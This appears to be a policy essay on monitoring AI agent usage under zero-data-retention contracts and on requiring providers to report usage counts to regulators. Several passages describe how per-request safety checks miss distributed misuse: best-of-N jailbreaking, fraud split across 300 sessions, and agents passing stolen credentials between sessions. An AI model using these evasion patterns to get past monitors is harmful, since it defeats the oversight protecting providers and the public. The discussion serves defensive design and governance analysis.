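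Anthropic doesn't ask users to consent to each study because its privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the analysis invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result. They respond by publishing how the tool works and what it finds. This lets users object, but it doesn't give them a choice about whether their conversations are included.

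Mehta suggests that published summaries could discourage people from asking about domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work, even if the summaries identify nobody. The paper does not measure this effect but proposes letting users opt out of the analysis. This option would create a problem for a trigger, because people who use agents for fraud would have a strong reason to opt out. A regulator could allow people to opt out of research while still including their activity in a few legally required counts. That would be easier to justify if the counts used only recorded facts, such as the number and value of refund requests, so that no model had to interpret what people wrote.

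Some people in the records had no choice about being included. Mr Holt complained to a shop about a kettle, and the shop's owner pasted his message into Claude. He may not know that an AI system processed it, and any setting that controlled whether the conversation was analysed would be in the owner's account.

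## Monitoring traffic that the provider does not keep

Some businesses can get a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. A bank with this term could have agents handling thousands of complaints a day, and the provider would have no transcripts to sample.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) need OpenAI's approval and must accept extra requirements. ZDR covers only some features. OpenAI's conversation storage and its API for agents keep content until the customer deletes it, even for ZDR customers. ZDR is not available on consumer ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

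Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents included business traffic, unlike the first studies of chat conversations, but it probably also misses ZDR customers, because a sample of stored requests can't include deleted ones. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to ask for ZDR, so usage figures may understate how far agents have spread into fields where mistakes are most serious.

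### Harm spread over many requests

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's software can still check each request during processing, block anything dangerous, and then discard the text. Because API customers usually resend the whole conversation with every request, these checks can catch harm that builds up within one conversation, but not harm spread over several.

Suppose a fraudster sends the shop 300 complaints under different names. The shop's agent opens a new conversation for each and refunds £40, always to the same card. Each complaint looks like Mr Holt's, and each refund is below the £50 limit, but together they cost the shop £12,000. Software that checks each request and then discards it would classify all 300 refunds as ordinary.

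A running total of refunds to each card would expose this fraud without storing any conversations, but only if somebody had thought to keep one. Other patterns are harder to anticipate. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An ordinary administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack, which only a system that reads both conversations could recognise.

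Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a simpler case, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The safeguards miss the successful request, so the best evidence of the attack is the long run of failed attempts before it.

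Agents can also divide an attack among themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations and that Anthropic had documented in September. In that operation, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### The dispute over 30 days

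Anthropic first responded by ending ZDR for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it required all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days. The change affected businesses with ZDR, including those that rented the models through a cloud company, but not consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

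Many businesses objected to the retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated the GDPR and other privacy rules. This probably overstates the law, since the GDPR sets conditions on storage but does not ban it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a practical obstacle: when a business adds another company to those holding its data, it has to notify all its own customers and update contracts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions.

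In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests while preserving ZDR.

A day later, CNA reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. The source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months, so it was probably not just a reply to OpenAI. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Because EFS was not ready, Anthropic temporarily offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Until the public beta opened on 23 November, most of these customers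 could use the models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic evidently judged either that the risk from these customers was tolerable for a few months or that losing them would be worse.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system in outline:

1. A customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check it individually, as they already do under ZDR.
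2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
3. Automated systems read related requests together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop.
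4. When the systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate with its own records, and can choose to share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

In the kettle fraud, OpenAI might learn only that the shop's account had produced a serious fraud alert, and the shop would have to work out that 300 refunds had gone to one card. The rule that staff never see content has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review, even under ZDR.

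OpenAI's documentation, which by late November cited a technical white paper on PSP, describes more than one arrangement. ZDR with PSP requires customer-controlled storage. Private Retention with PSP keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. That exception suggests that these customers may depend on OpenAI's policy as well as on encryption. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from specific customers for particular models after written notice. It may then let staff read flagged content if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

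Both companies accept that a system can't detect behaviour over time without a stored record of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the August disagreement was about who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

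### What the companies had released by December 2026

EFS opened to eligible organisations on the Claude Platform (Anthropic's own API service), the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The customer's cloud account holds 30 days of encrypted records. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible attack, the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations.

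The alert sent to the customer, called a Safety Case, includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. It does not contain the prompts or responses. Alerting the customer works well if someone has stolen one of its passwords. If the customer is the attacker, the alert reveals that its activity has been flagged, and Anthropic has no transcript to check the customer's explanation against.

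Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on the Claude Platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. A business that moved its refund agent to Managed Agents would therefore leave that agent's sessions with Anthropic, even if it used EFS for everything else.

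OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September, and by late November its documentation listed both versions among the controls for approved customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company monitors its frontier models in "most" of the settings where staff or customers use them, and wherever its own staff use them with tools. This leaves an unspecified amount of customer traffic without such monitoring. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing.

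| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | What the provider learns | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | The customer, if it keeps a copy | Results of checks on single requests | The customer |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Patterns across requests, with the text | Approved reviewers |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | Category and severity of a risk | The customer |
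| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Category and severity of a risk | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| EFS | The customer, for 30 days | An alert and monitoring metadata | The customer |

### Whether misuse alerts could produce counts

Either company could count its alerts by category each month, but the counts would make a poor trigger. Suppose a provider's software scans a million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 80 of the attacks and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other sessions. That produces about 1,080 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. If an update halves the false alarms, the total drops by 46% even though the number of attacks is the same.

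Reviews by customers could help correct this. Under EFS, the customer's security team reports back to Anthropic on flagged transcripts, so Anthropic could count confirmed cases separately. However, a company might be slow to confirm that its own agent had broken into someone else's database. OpenAI depends on customers choosing to share information, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had not explained how it would handle false positives.

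Many triggers also depend on activity that the alerts don't cover. Anthropic scans for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. An ordinary refund that nobody approved should not raise an alert, so neither system would supply the number that the refund rule depends on.

The simplest addition would be a running total of the number and value of refund calls. A program would update it while the provider processes each request, and the provider could then discard the request as usual. ZDR would not make this technically impossible, because the total contains no prompts or responses. Providers already keep some figures about these customers. For example, OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes usage statistics and billing information. But a refund amount comes from the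 content itself, so a provider might need its customers' agreement, or a legal duty, before keeping even a total.

A counter that looks at one request at a time couldn't measure how long an agent had worked alone, or find an approval that a person gave in a separate conversation. Software has to link requests for that, as the scans in PSP and EFS are designed to do. The scans would need to count a fixed list of activities and report the totals on a schedule, even when nothing looked wrong. They would also need to report how many sessions they had read, because a regulator could otherwise mistake a fall in coverage for a fall in a counted activity, such as refunds.

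These totals would need privacy protection too, because one shop's monthly refunds are commercially sensitive. Each shop's software could add random noise before sending its total, and the provider could release only the sum. If 1,000 shops each added noise at ε = 1, enough to mask a single refund, the sum would typically be wrong by a few dozen, which is negligible against a threshold of 100,000. Hiding a whole shop's contribution would take much more noise.

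A national total would also have to combine figures from different companies. For EFS on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so the total would need the cloud companies' counts as well as Anthropic's. It would also need a separate count of hosted agent sessions, which fall outside EFS. The companies would have to revise their promises to customers too, because Anthropic says it uses EFS data only for automated safety monitoring, and counting ordinary refunds for a regulator would be a new purpose.

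### The privacy case against each design

Under its June rule, Anthropic holds conversations that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. In 2025, during a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. The June rule removes that protection for 30 days, and for up to two years if Anthropic flags the content.

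PSP prevents OpenAI's employees from reading the conversations, but its software still has to decrypt and read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published in August, stresses this distinction and criticizes both companies for not having published their criteria for unsafe use or an independent audit. Without the criteria, a hospital can't predict whether its questions about dangerous pathogens will raise an alert. The signal contains no text, but it could still harm a customer, for example by linking a named bank to a severe cyber risk. A customer that OpenAI flags by mistake may have to hand over its private conversations to clear its name.

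EFS leaves customers with more work and another set of records to protect. Under ordinary ZDR, a shop could delete each conversation as soon as it had dealt with the complaint. With EFS, it has to keep 30 days of conversations in its cloud account, possibly including the model's reasoning. As of August, neither company had said whether a court could demand such records in a suit against the AI company. Exame reports that the customer's own staff can't read the stored files directly because the files are in a protected format. To investigate an alert, staff would presumably have to match the transcript identifiers to their own records. A shop that had deleted its records to protect Mr Holt might then be unable to check what its agent had done.

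Both PSP and EFS also require customers to trust software that the provider can change. The abstract of a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for systems of this kind (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). A customer that holds the encryption keys can refuse access altogether, but the keys don't let it check what a scan looked for. Hardware-based proof of which code ran could help. Until then, customers would have to trust the provider that a scan for cyberattacks had not been changed to count their refunds too.

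## Requiring providers to report usage to government

A provider could keep a running total of the refunds its models request, even for customers whose conversations it deletes. A regulator would learn that total only if the provider volunteered it or the law required it. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require companies to describe their safety plans and report serious accidents, but none requires a regular count of what agents do.

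### What governments cannot know today

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues for closing the information asymmetry between providers and governments, meaning the gap in what each knows about how providers' systems are used. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convene experts, which is slow and irregular. The paper distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. The refund rule needs monitoring because a single count could not show that refunds were approaching the limit.

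They predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to address, and lawmakers would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry. They also predicted that the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests. This last prediction has partly come true, since the most detailed figures on agent use come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity, which chose what to measure. The figures may well be accurate, but a company has little reason to start by measuring what a regulator most needs to know.

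Whittlestone and Clark's own proposal would not produce a refund count, however. In a footnote, they say that governments should analyse what is commercially available and not seek privileged access to company information. A government can buy access to a model and test it for bias, as researchers have done with facial recognition, but such tests don't show what other customers do with the model. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to report usage figures under a stricter proposal.

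Chan and colleagues extend the argument to agents. Some harms build up slowly and across many companies. An agent that screens, interviews and hires applicants and then reviews their work might be biased in a way that is visible only when somebody compares many employers. An agent may also give both financial and legal advice, which different agencies regulate, so each agency would see only part of what the agent does.

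*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the missing information into three kinds: which businesses build on which models, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. It argues that governments need to link all three. Suppose a regulator receives 300 complaints in a month about wrongful refunds by agents. If agents issued 3,000 refunds that month, one in ten went wrong and a new rule might be urgent. If they issued three million, the rate is one in 10,000, and the regulator would do better to investigate a few shops. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart without the total number of refunds, which only the providers could supply.

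Companies' own decisions are also hard to judge without usage figures. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US civil liberties organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, Nicholas (2024) calls this the "use case information gap". Researchers found in 2024 that chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Outsiders could not tell whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful answers it withheld, because they did not know how many people had been asking. Figures can also ease fears. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge in cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before.

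Usage reports are useful only if the government can act on them. Nicholas cites scholars who found that transparency schemes often fail because nobody with power uses the results, and that companies can exploit disclosure rules to tie up officials' time. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks. These constraints favour requiring a short report tied to a particular decision over imposing a broad duty to disclose.

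### What the present rules require

The table covers the main rules and proposals. "General-purpose" models are those, such as Claude and GPT, that can perform many different tasks.

| Rule | Status | What companies report | Regular usage counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Registration, serious incidents | No |
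| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Notice that a model will cross the training threshold; serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary; 24 signatories by July 2026 | Safety framework, a report on each model, details of incidents | No |
| European Commission information requests | Available under Article 91 of the AI Act | Whatever the Commission needs to check compliance | No, but it could ask for a figure |
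| California, SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, model reports, critical incidents, summaries of risk assessments of internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework, incidents | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Grouped by OpenAI with the two laws above | The same core elements, on OpenAI's account | None among those elements |
| US Commerce Department rule | Proposed in September 2024, not finalised before its legal basis changed | Quarterly reports on large training runs, computing clusters and safety tests | No |
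| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None among those commitments |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Incidents | Not part of the incident duty |

These rules mostly call for safety documents, which describe what a company tested or plans to do, and incident reports, which each describe one event that went wrong. A usage count gives the number of times something happened, whether or not it caused harm. If agents correctly issued refunds for 200,000 broken kettles without human approval, no safety document or incident report would record this, although the refund rule would apply.

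*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six sets of AI rules from around the world on how well they cover each layer of an AI system. The source data and model layers average 2.3 each, but four of the six sets score zero at the agent layer. The paper attributes this to the fact that the debate began when lawmakers were worried about training data and model behaviour.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models tie reporting to a model's development and release. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a provider notifies the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. A signatory to the code of practice also submits its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. None of these documents would change if, for example, customers began using the model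 to process ten times as many refunds.

The AI Act gives a usage figure legal weight in one place, Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. These include the number of registered end users, and the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. But the Act doesn't require providers to report that figure regularly, and it counts a shop with one refund agent the same as a bank with thousands. The EU's Digital Services Act comes much closer to a complete trigger. Online platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and platforms with more than 45 million have heavier duties. An AI law could copy this structure but count agents' actions instead of users.

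Stein and colleagues cite Article 72 of the AI Act as an example of reporting on systems in use. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Providers keep the monitoring plan in their technical documentation and don't regularly send figures to the authorities. Many agents, probably including the kettle shop's refund agent, also fall outside the high-risk category.

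The Commission's power to request information is currently the most direct way to get usage figures from providers. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to assess compliance, and a company that supplies incorrect figures risks a fine. The Commission must state its purpose and specify what it wants. It could ask how many tool calls a model made if the answer was relevant to the provider's duty to manage systemic risk. A trigger needs that figure every month, but the Commission would find it harder to justify monthly requests to gather statistics.

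California's SB 53 requires large developers to report regularly on deployed systems, but only those they use themselves. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries cover some agents that a count of customer traffic would miss, but they need not include usage counts. California and New York also place their duties on large developers, while many requests go through cloud resellers and companies that host open-weight models. Adding a usage count to either law would not cover those hosts unless lawmakers also changed who must report.

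In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above a set amount of computation and on large computing clusters. These reports would have been regular enough for a trigger, but they concerned how companies build models rather than how people use them. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

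The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't require providers to report usage to government. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Congress might even make it harder for states to require usage reporting. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the common parts of the state laws and then override state rules on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that courts would end up defining that phrase if Congress did not. The proposal defines safety risks narrowly, as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and self-improving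 AI. The law might therefore override a state rule requiring counts of agents used in hacking but leave a rule on refund fraud in place.

Incident reports can't substitute for usage counts, but the problems with incident reporting are a warning for anyone drafting a usage rule. The AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident when someone can establish a causal link to the system. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this is difficult for agents, because a model, several tools and the deployer's settings may all have contributed. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Counting refunds avoids the argument over which incidents are "critical", though officials would still have to define a refund.

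### Proposals that ask for usage data

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. It belongs with the proposals for reporting safety documents and incidents. Other proposals ask for information about use, but none is complete enough to trigger a response.

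| Proposal | Who reports | What | How often | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | Companies with popular consumer AI products | Summary statistics on use in areas such as health, finance and education | Not specified | The public |
| Stein and colleagues | Companies that host models or build applications | Volume by industry and region, tool use, purposes, misuse | Possibly a regular stream; no fixed period | Governments and AI safety institutes |
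| Chan and colleagues | Deployers and tool owners | Activity logs, with access at different levels of detail | Records kept continuously | Regulators, as needed |
| *Regulating AI Agents* | Not specified | Ongoing visibility into how agents behave | Ongoing | Regulators, perhaps through the AI Office |

Nicholas describes two ways to prepare a public transparency report. Experts can ask a company questions, such as how often people ask its chatbot about a particular disease, or the company can look for common uses in its data and publish them. Experts' questions produce more useful answers, but those answers can be misread. For example, after news that a chatbot had given someone dangerous advice about the disease, some users would ask about it to check whether the chatbot still gave that advice. Publishing common uses can reveal ones that no expert thought to ask about.

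These reports would be voluntary. Nicholas excludes business services because they raise further trade secrecy problems, so the reports would not cover the kettle shop's agent. He acknowledges that a company with full control over its report can turn it into marketing. By August 2024, only Microsoft had published a transparency report after signing one of the government-backed AI commitments, and he judged it to be largely marketing language and statistics without context. Anthropic's and OpenAI's later studies are far more informative, but the companies still decide what to publish and when.

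Stein and colleagues come closest to specifying what providers would report, listing figures that governments could request and a drawback of each. Usage volume by industry could show that a critical sector depends on one model, but competitors could use it to find gaps in the market. The degree of tool use would indicate how independently systems operate, though a list of the tools might reveal proprietary information. Figures on refused requests and closed accounts would show the scale of misuse, but a company could lower them by checking less carefully for misuse.

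Usage reporting could be voluntary or compulsory. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, which has been suggested as a model for voluntary reporting. Such arrangements are flexible, but the companies on the best terms with the government may supply most of the information. The office can also require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A trigger needs compulsory reporting, because a provider close to the threshold would have the strongest reason to stop volunteering its figures.

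*Regulating AI Agents* suggests that the AI Office or another central body could start by pooling the information that companies already report under the AI Act. This would help connect incidents involving several companies, but it would not provide usage counts if none of the reports include them.

In a 2026 study of public agent tools, Stein compares four ways to monitor agents and concludes that provider data can identify groups of users precisely but probably miss the uses with the highest stakes. Compulsory surveys of regulated companies can reach those uses. A financial regulator could ask banks directly about agents they run on their own machines and use providers' reports for everything else.

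### A minimal reporting form

According to Khan, a workable reporting duty has to specify what a report contains, how often companies file it, where they send it, and who settles disputes over what they withhold. She also recommends a confidential full version so a regulator can check that the public one is complete. The form below applies this to the refund rule. The figures are invented and cover one provider's activity in one country for one month.

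| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reporting company and service | The company whose servers ran the model; all services included |
| Period and country | March 2027; customers with a UK billing address |
| Tool calls processed | 4 billion |
| Calls requesting a refund | 900,000 |
| Approval recorded | By a person: 620,000; by an automated check only: 190,000; none: 90,000 |
| Value of each refund | Under £50: 780,000; £50 to £500: 110,000; over £500: 10,000 |
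| Customer accounts making refund requests | 2,400 |
| Tool calls not examined | 12% of the estimated total, with reasons |
| Method | Complete count, tool list version 3; version 2 would have found 870,000 refund requests |
| Responsible officer | Name and signature |

**Who files.** The company that runs the model would file the form, whether or not it trained the model. When the kettle shop uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS would file, because Anthropic cannot see the traffic. A company hosting open-weight models would file too. This counts each request once, as long as companies that only forward requests to another host do not also file. A host that processes fewer than 1,000 tool calls a month could skip the form, since it could add fewer than 1,000 refunds to a total in the hundreds of thousands.

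The unit is one request by a model to issue a refund. Providers can count these requests even on the API, where they cannot reliably reconstruct sessions. They should count each request when the model produces it and ignore the copies that come back in the conversation history, or a long conversation would count the same refund many times. The count measures requests rather than payments, so if the payment company's system fails and the agent tries again, one refund counts as two requests.

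In this example, whether unapproved refunds exceed the rule's limit of 100,000 depends on whether automated checks count as approval. If they do, 90,000 refunds lacked approval. If only a person's approval counts, 280,000 did. The form therefore reports automated checks and human approvals separately, so the rule can specify which ones count. The provider should record a person's approval only when the customer's software marks it in the request, because guessing from the conversation would be unreliable, as it was in Anthropic's study of API calls. Some customers won't add the mark at first, so the early figures will overstate unapproved refunds. That gives shops that do check refunds a reason to add it.

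A reporting form for a refund rule needs to cover only refunds, but a wider form could have a short fixed list of categories, such as moving money, sending messages outside the company, changing records and running code. Each category should describe an action that a program can recognise from the tool and its settings. The list would also need an "other" category. As Khan points out, a US agency usually has to give public notice and take comments before changing a binding list, so officials should expect to work with the same list for a year or more.

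The provider counts usage by calendar month, to match the rule, and files within about two weeks of the month's end. Quarterly filing would take less work but would be risky at current rates of growth. Codex's weekly users grew by roughly 38% a month in early 2026. At that rate, a count would grow about 2.6-fold in three months, so a provider just below the limit in one quarterly report could be far above it by the next.

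The aggregation minimum, the smallest number of accounts a reported count can be based on, should apply to breakdowns and not to the main total. Suppose one large retailer's agents issue 150,000 refunds without approval. A rule that hid any count based on fewer than 100 accounts would remove the figure that should trigger the response. The regulator should receive the total however few accounts produced it, without customer names. If the provider also breaks refunds down by industry, it should merge industries with fewer than, say, 20 accounts. Published tables need stricter protection, such as withholding a figure when one or two companies account for most of it. The minimum would also hide the first case of a rare and severe misuse, but an incident report should cover that.

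In the example, the provider did not examine 12% of tool calls, perhaps because its counter didn't cover the service they came from. If those calls resembled the rest, the full number of refunds with no recorded approval would be about 102,000 instead of 90,000, which is over the limit. A regulator who saw only the 90,000 would not know that the total might be over the limit. When the provider changes its list of refund tools, it should also report what the old list would have found, so that nobody mistakes the 30,000 difference for growth. The signature makes somebody answerable for the figures but doesn't ensure they are accurate, so checking them requires separate duties.

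The regulator receives the form in confidence and publishes, at most, a total across all providers. It may use the figures only to apply the rule and to produce statistics. Chan and colleagues distinguish aggregated information, records with names removed, and records that identify people, and recommend giving officials the least detail that serves their purpose. The form contains only aggregates. To learn which shops were behind the 90,000 refunds, an official would have to make a separate request and persuade an independent decision-maker that the need was compelling. A statistics office could instead receive the forms and tell the regulator only whether the total had passed the limit, which would keep the figures away from the officials who enforce other laws.

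### Commercial secrets and cost

Providers could object that the figures would help their competitors. Stein and colleagues accept that usage by industry and region is commercially sensitive, but add that publishing a limited amount could encourage competition. Filing the figures confidentially would answer most of this objection. Nicholas notes that US drug regulators already make companies share clinical trial data with researchers without exposing patients to major privacy risks, so requiring companies to share sensitive data can work. However, Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries complete confidentiality has brought commercial interests into conflict with public safety, because outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator acted on what it knew. Publishing the combined total would allow some outside scrutiny. But if two providers ran nearly all the refund agents, each could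 work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, so the regulator should then publish only whether the total had crossed the limit.

Cost is a weaker objection for large providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Google already record how many tokens each request uses, for billing. These records do not show whether a refund took place, so a provider would still have to build a list of refund tools and a counter. Small hosts would spread this work over fewer customers, which is another reason to exempt the smallest.

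The government also has to pay staff to handle the reports. *Regulating AI Agents* puts base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and far more at AI companies. An office that struggles to hire experts could still read ten numbers a month from each provider, but it could not analyse detailed activity logs. This is a practical reason to keep the form short even if providers could supply more. In the US, the Paperwork Reduction Act also limits the burden on companies by generally requiring a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions.

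### Surveillance and misuse of the figures

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in much of daily life, information about agents becomes information about people. Governments would also find agents easier to watch than humans, since most agent activity passes through a few companies. A monthly total of refunds reveals almost nothing about Daniel Holt or the shop that refunded his kettle. The greater danger is that a government could later add fields. Once every provider has software that counts refunds and reports them to a regulator, a minister could ask for the number of people in each region seeking advice about immigration or abortion. That table might meet every aggregation minimum and still help a government decide where to send police.

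The best protection is to list the form's fields in the law, so that adding one requires a public decision, and to limit them to what agents do with tools, which would exclude the subjects of people's conversations. This would make the form less useful for research, because the law would block harmless questions along with dangerous ones, but that seems acceptable for a form meant to trigger a response. The government would still learn from the form which providers have the most refund traffic, and the police could use that to decide where to seek warrants. A rule restricting the figures to their original purpose would reduce this risk, provided that someone outside the regulator enforced it.

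Fraudsters could use the figures too. Stein and colleagues note that information about misuse can help attackers, and fraudsters who read a published rule about refunds over £500 would know to ask for £499. The form counts refunds of every size so that such a shift would show up as a rise in the lower bands. Counting all refunds, whether or not they look suspicious, also avoids discouraging providers from improving their fraud detection. A provider that improved its detection would report the same number of refunds as before, whereas its figures would look worse if it reported only detected fraud.

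The figures could also mislead honest readers. The provider with the most refund requests may have the most shops as customers, and a politician could present its total as proof that its agents are dangerous. The confidential form lets the regulator compare refund requests with the number of accounts and total tool calls before drawing conclusions. If the regulator publishes only the combined total for all providers, readers can't use it to rank them.

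### Legal limits on bulk reporting

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, including those of business records. A 2018 New York City ordinance, meant to help find illegal short-term rentals, required platforms such as Airbnb to send the city a monthly report on the rentals they handled, including each host's name and address, the number of days rented and the fees. Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued, and in *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) a federal district judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the companies had a protected interest in records they kept private, and that they were likely to show that the demand was unreasonable. The ordinance covered a huge number of hosts, most of whom the city had no reason to suspect. The two sides settled in 2020, and the city adopted a narrower law.

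Like that ordinance, the refund form is compulsory and monthly, and it covers every customer without suspicion of any of them. But it contains totals, with no names, addresses or individual transactions, and nobody could use it to prosecute a shop. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to require reports from companies if the demand is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information. Ten defined figures tied to a stated rule should meet that standard much more easily than a demand for all conversations in which an agent moved money.

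Even reports that name customers can be lawful. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' objections to a rule that made them report large cash transactions and identify the people involved. That rule covered only transactions above a set amount, whereas New York's Airbnb ordinance covered ordinary hosts as well as suspicious ones. If a regulator needed reports of individual refunds, setting a high minimum value would make its rule more like the banking rule than the Airbnb ordinance. The Airbnb ruling was also a preliminary decision by one trial court, so other courts need not follow it. It still shows what a provider would argue, and the provider could add that its customers' prompts are more private than a rental address.

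A reporting law should also let companies object before they face a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. A provider could use the same kind of review to contest a new field on the refund form or an order to identify the customers behind a total.

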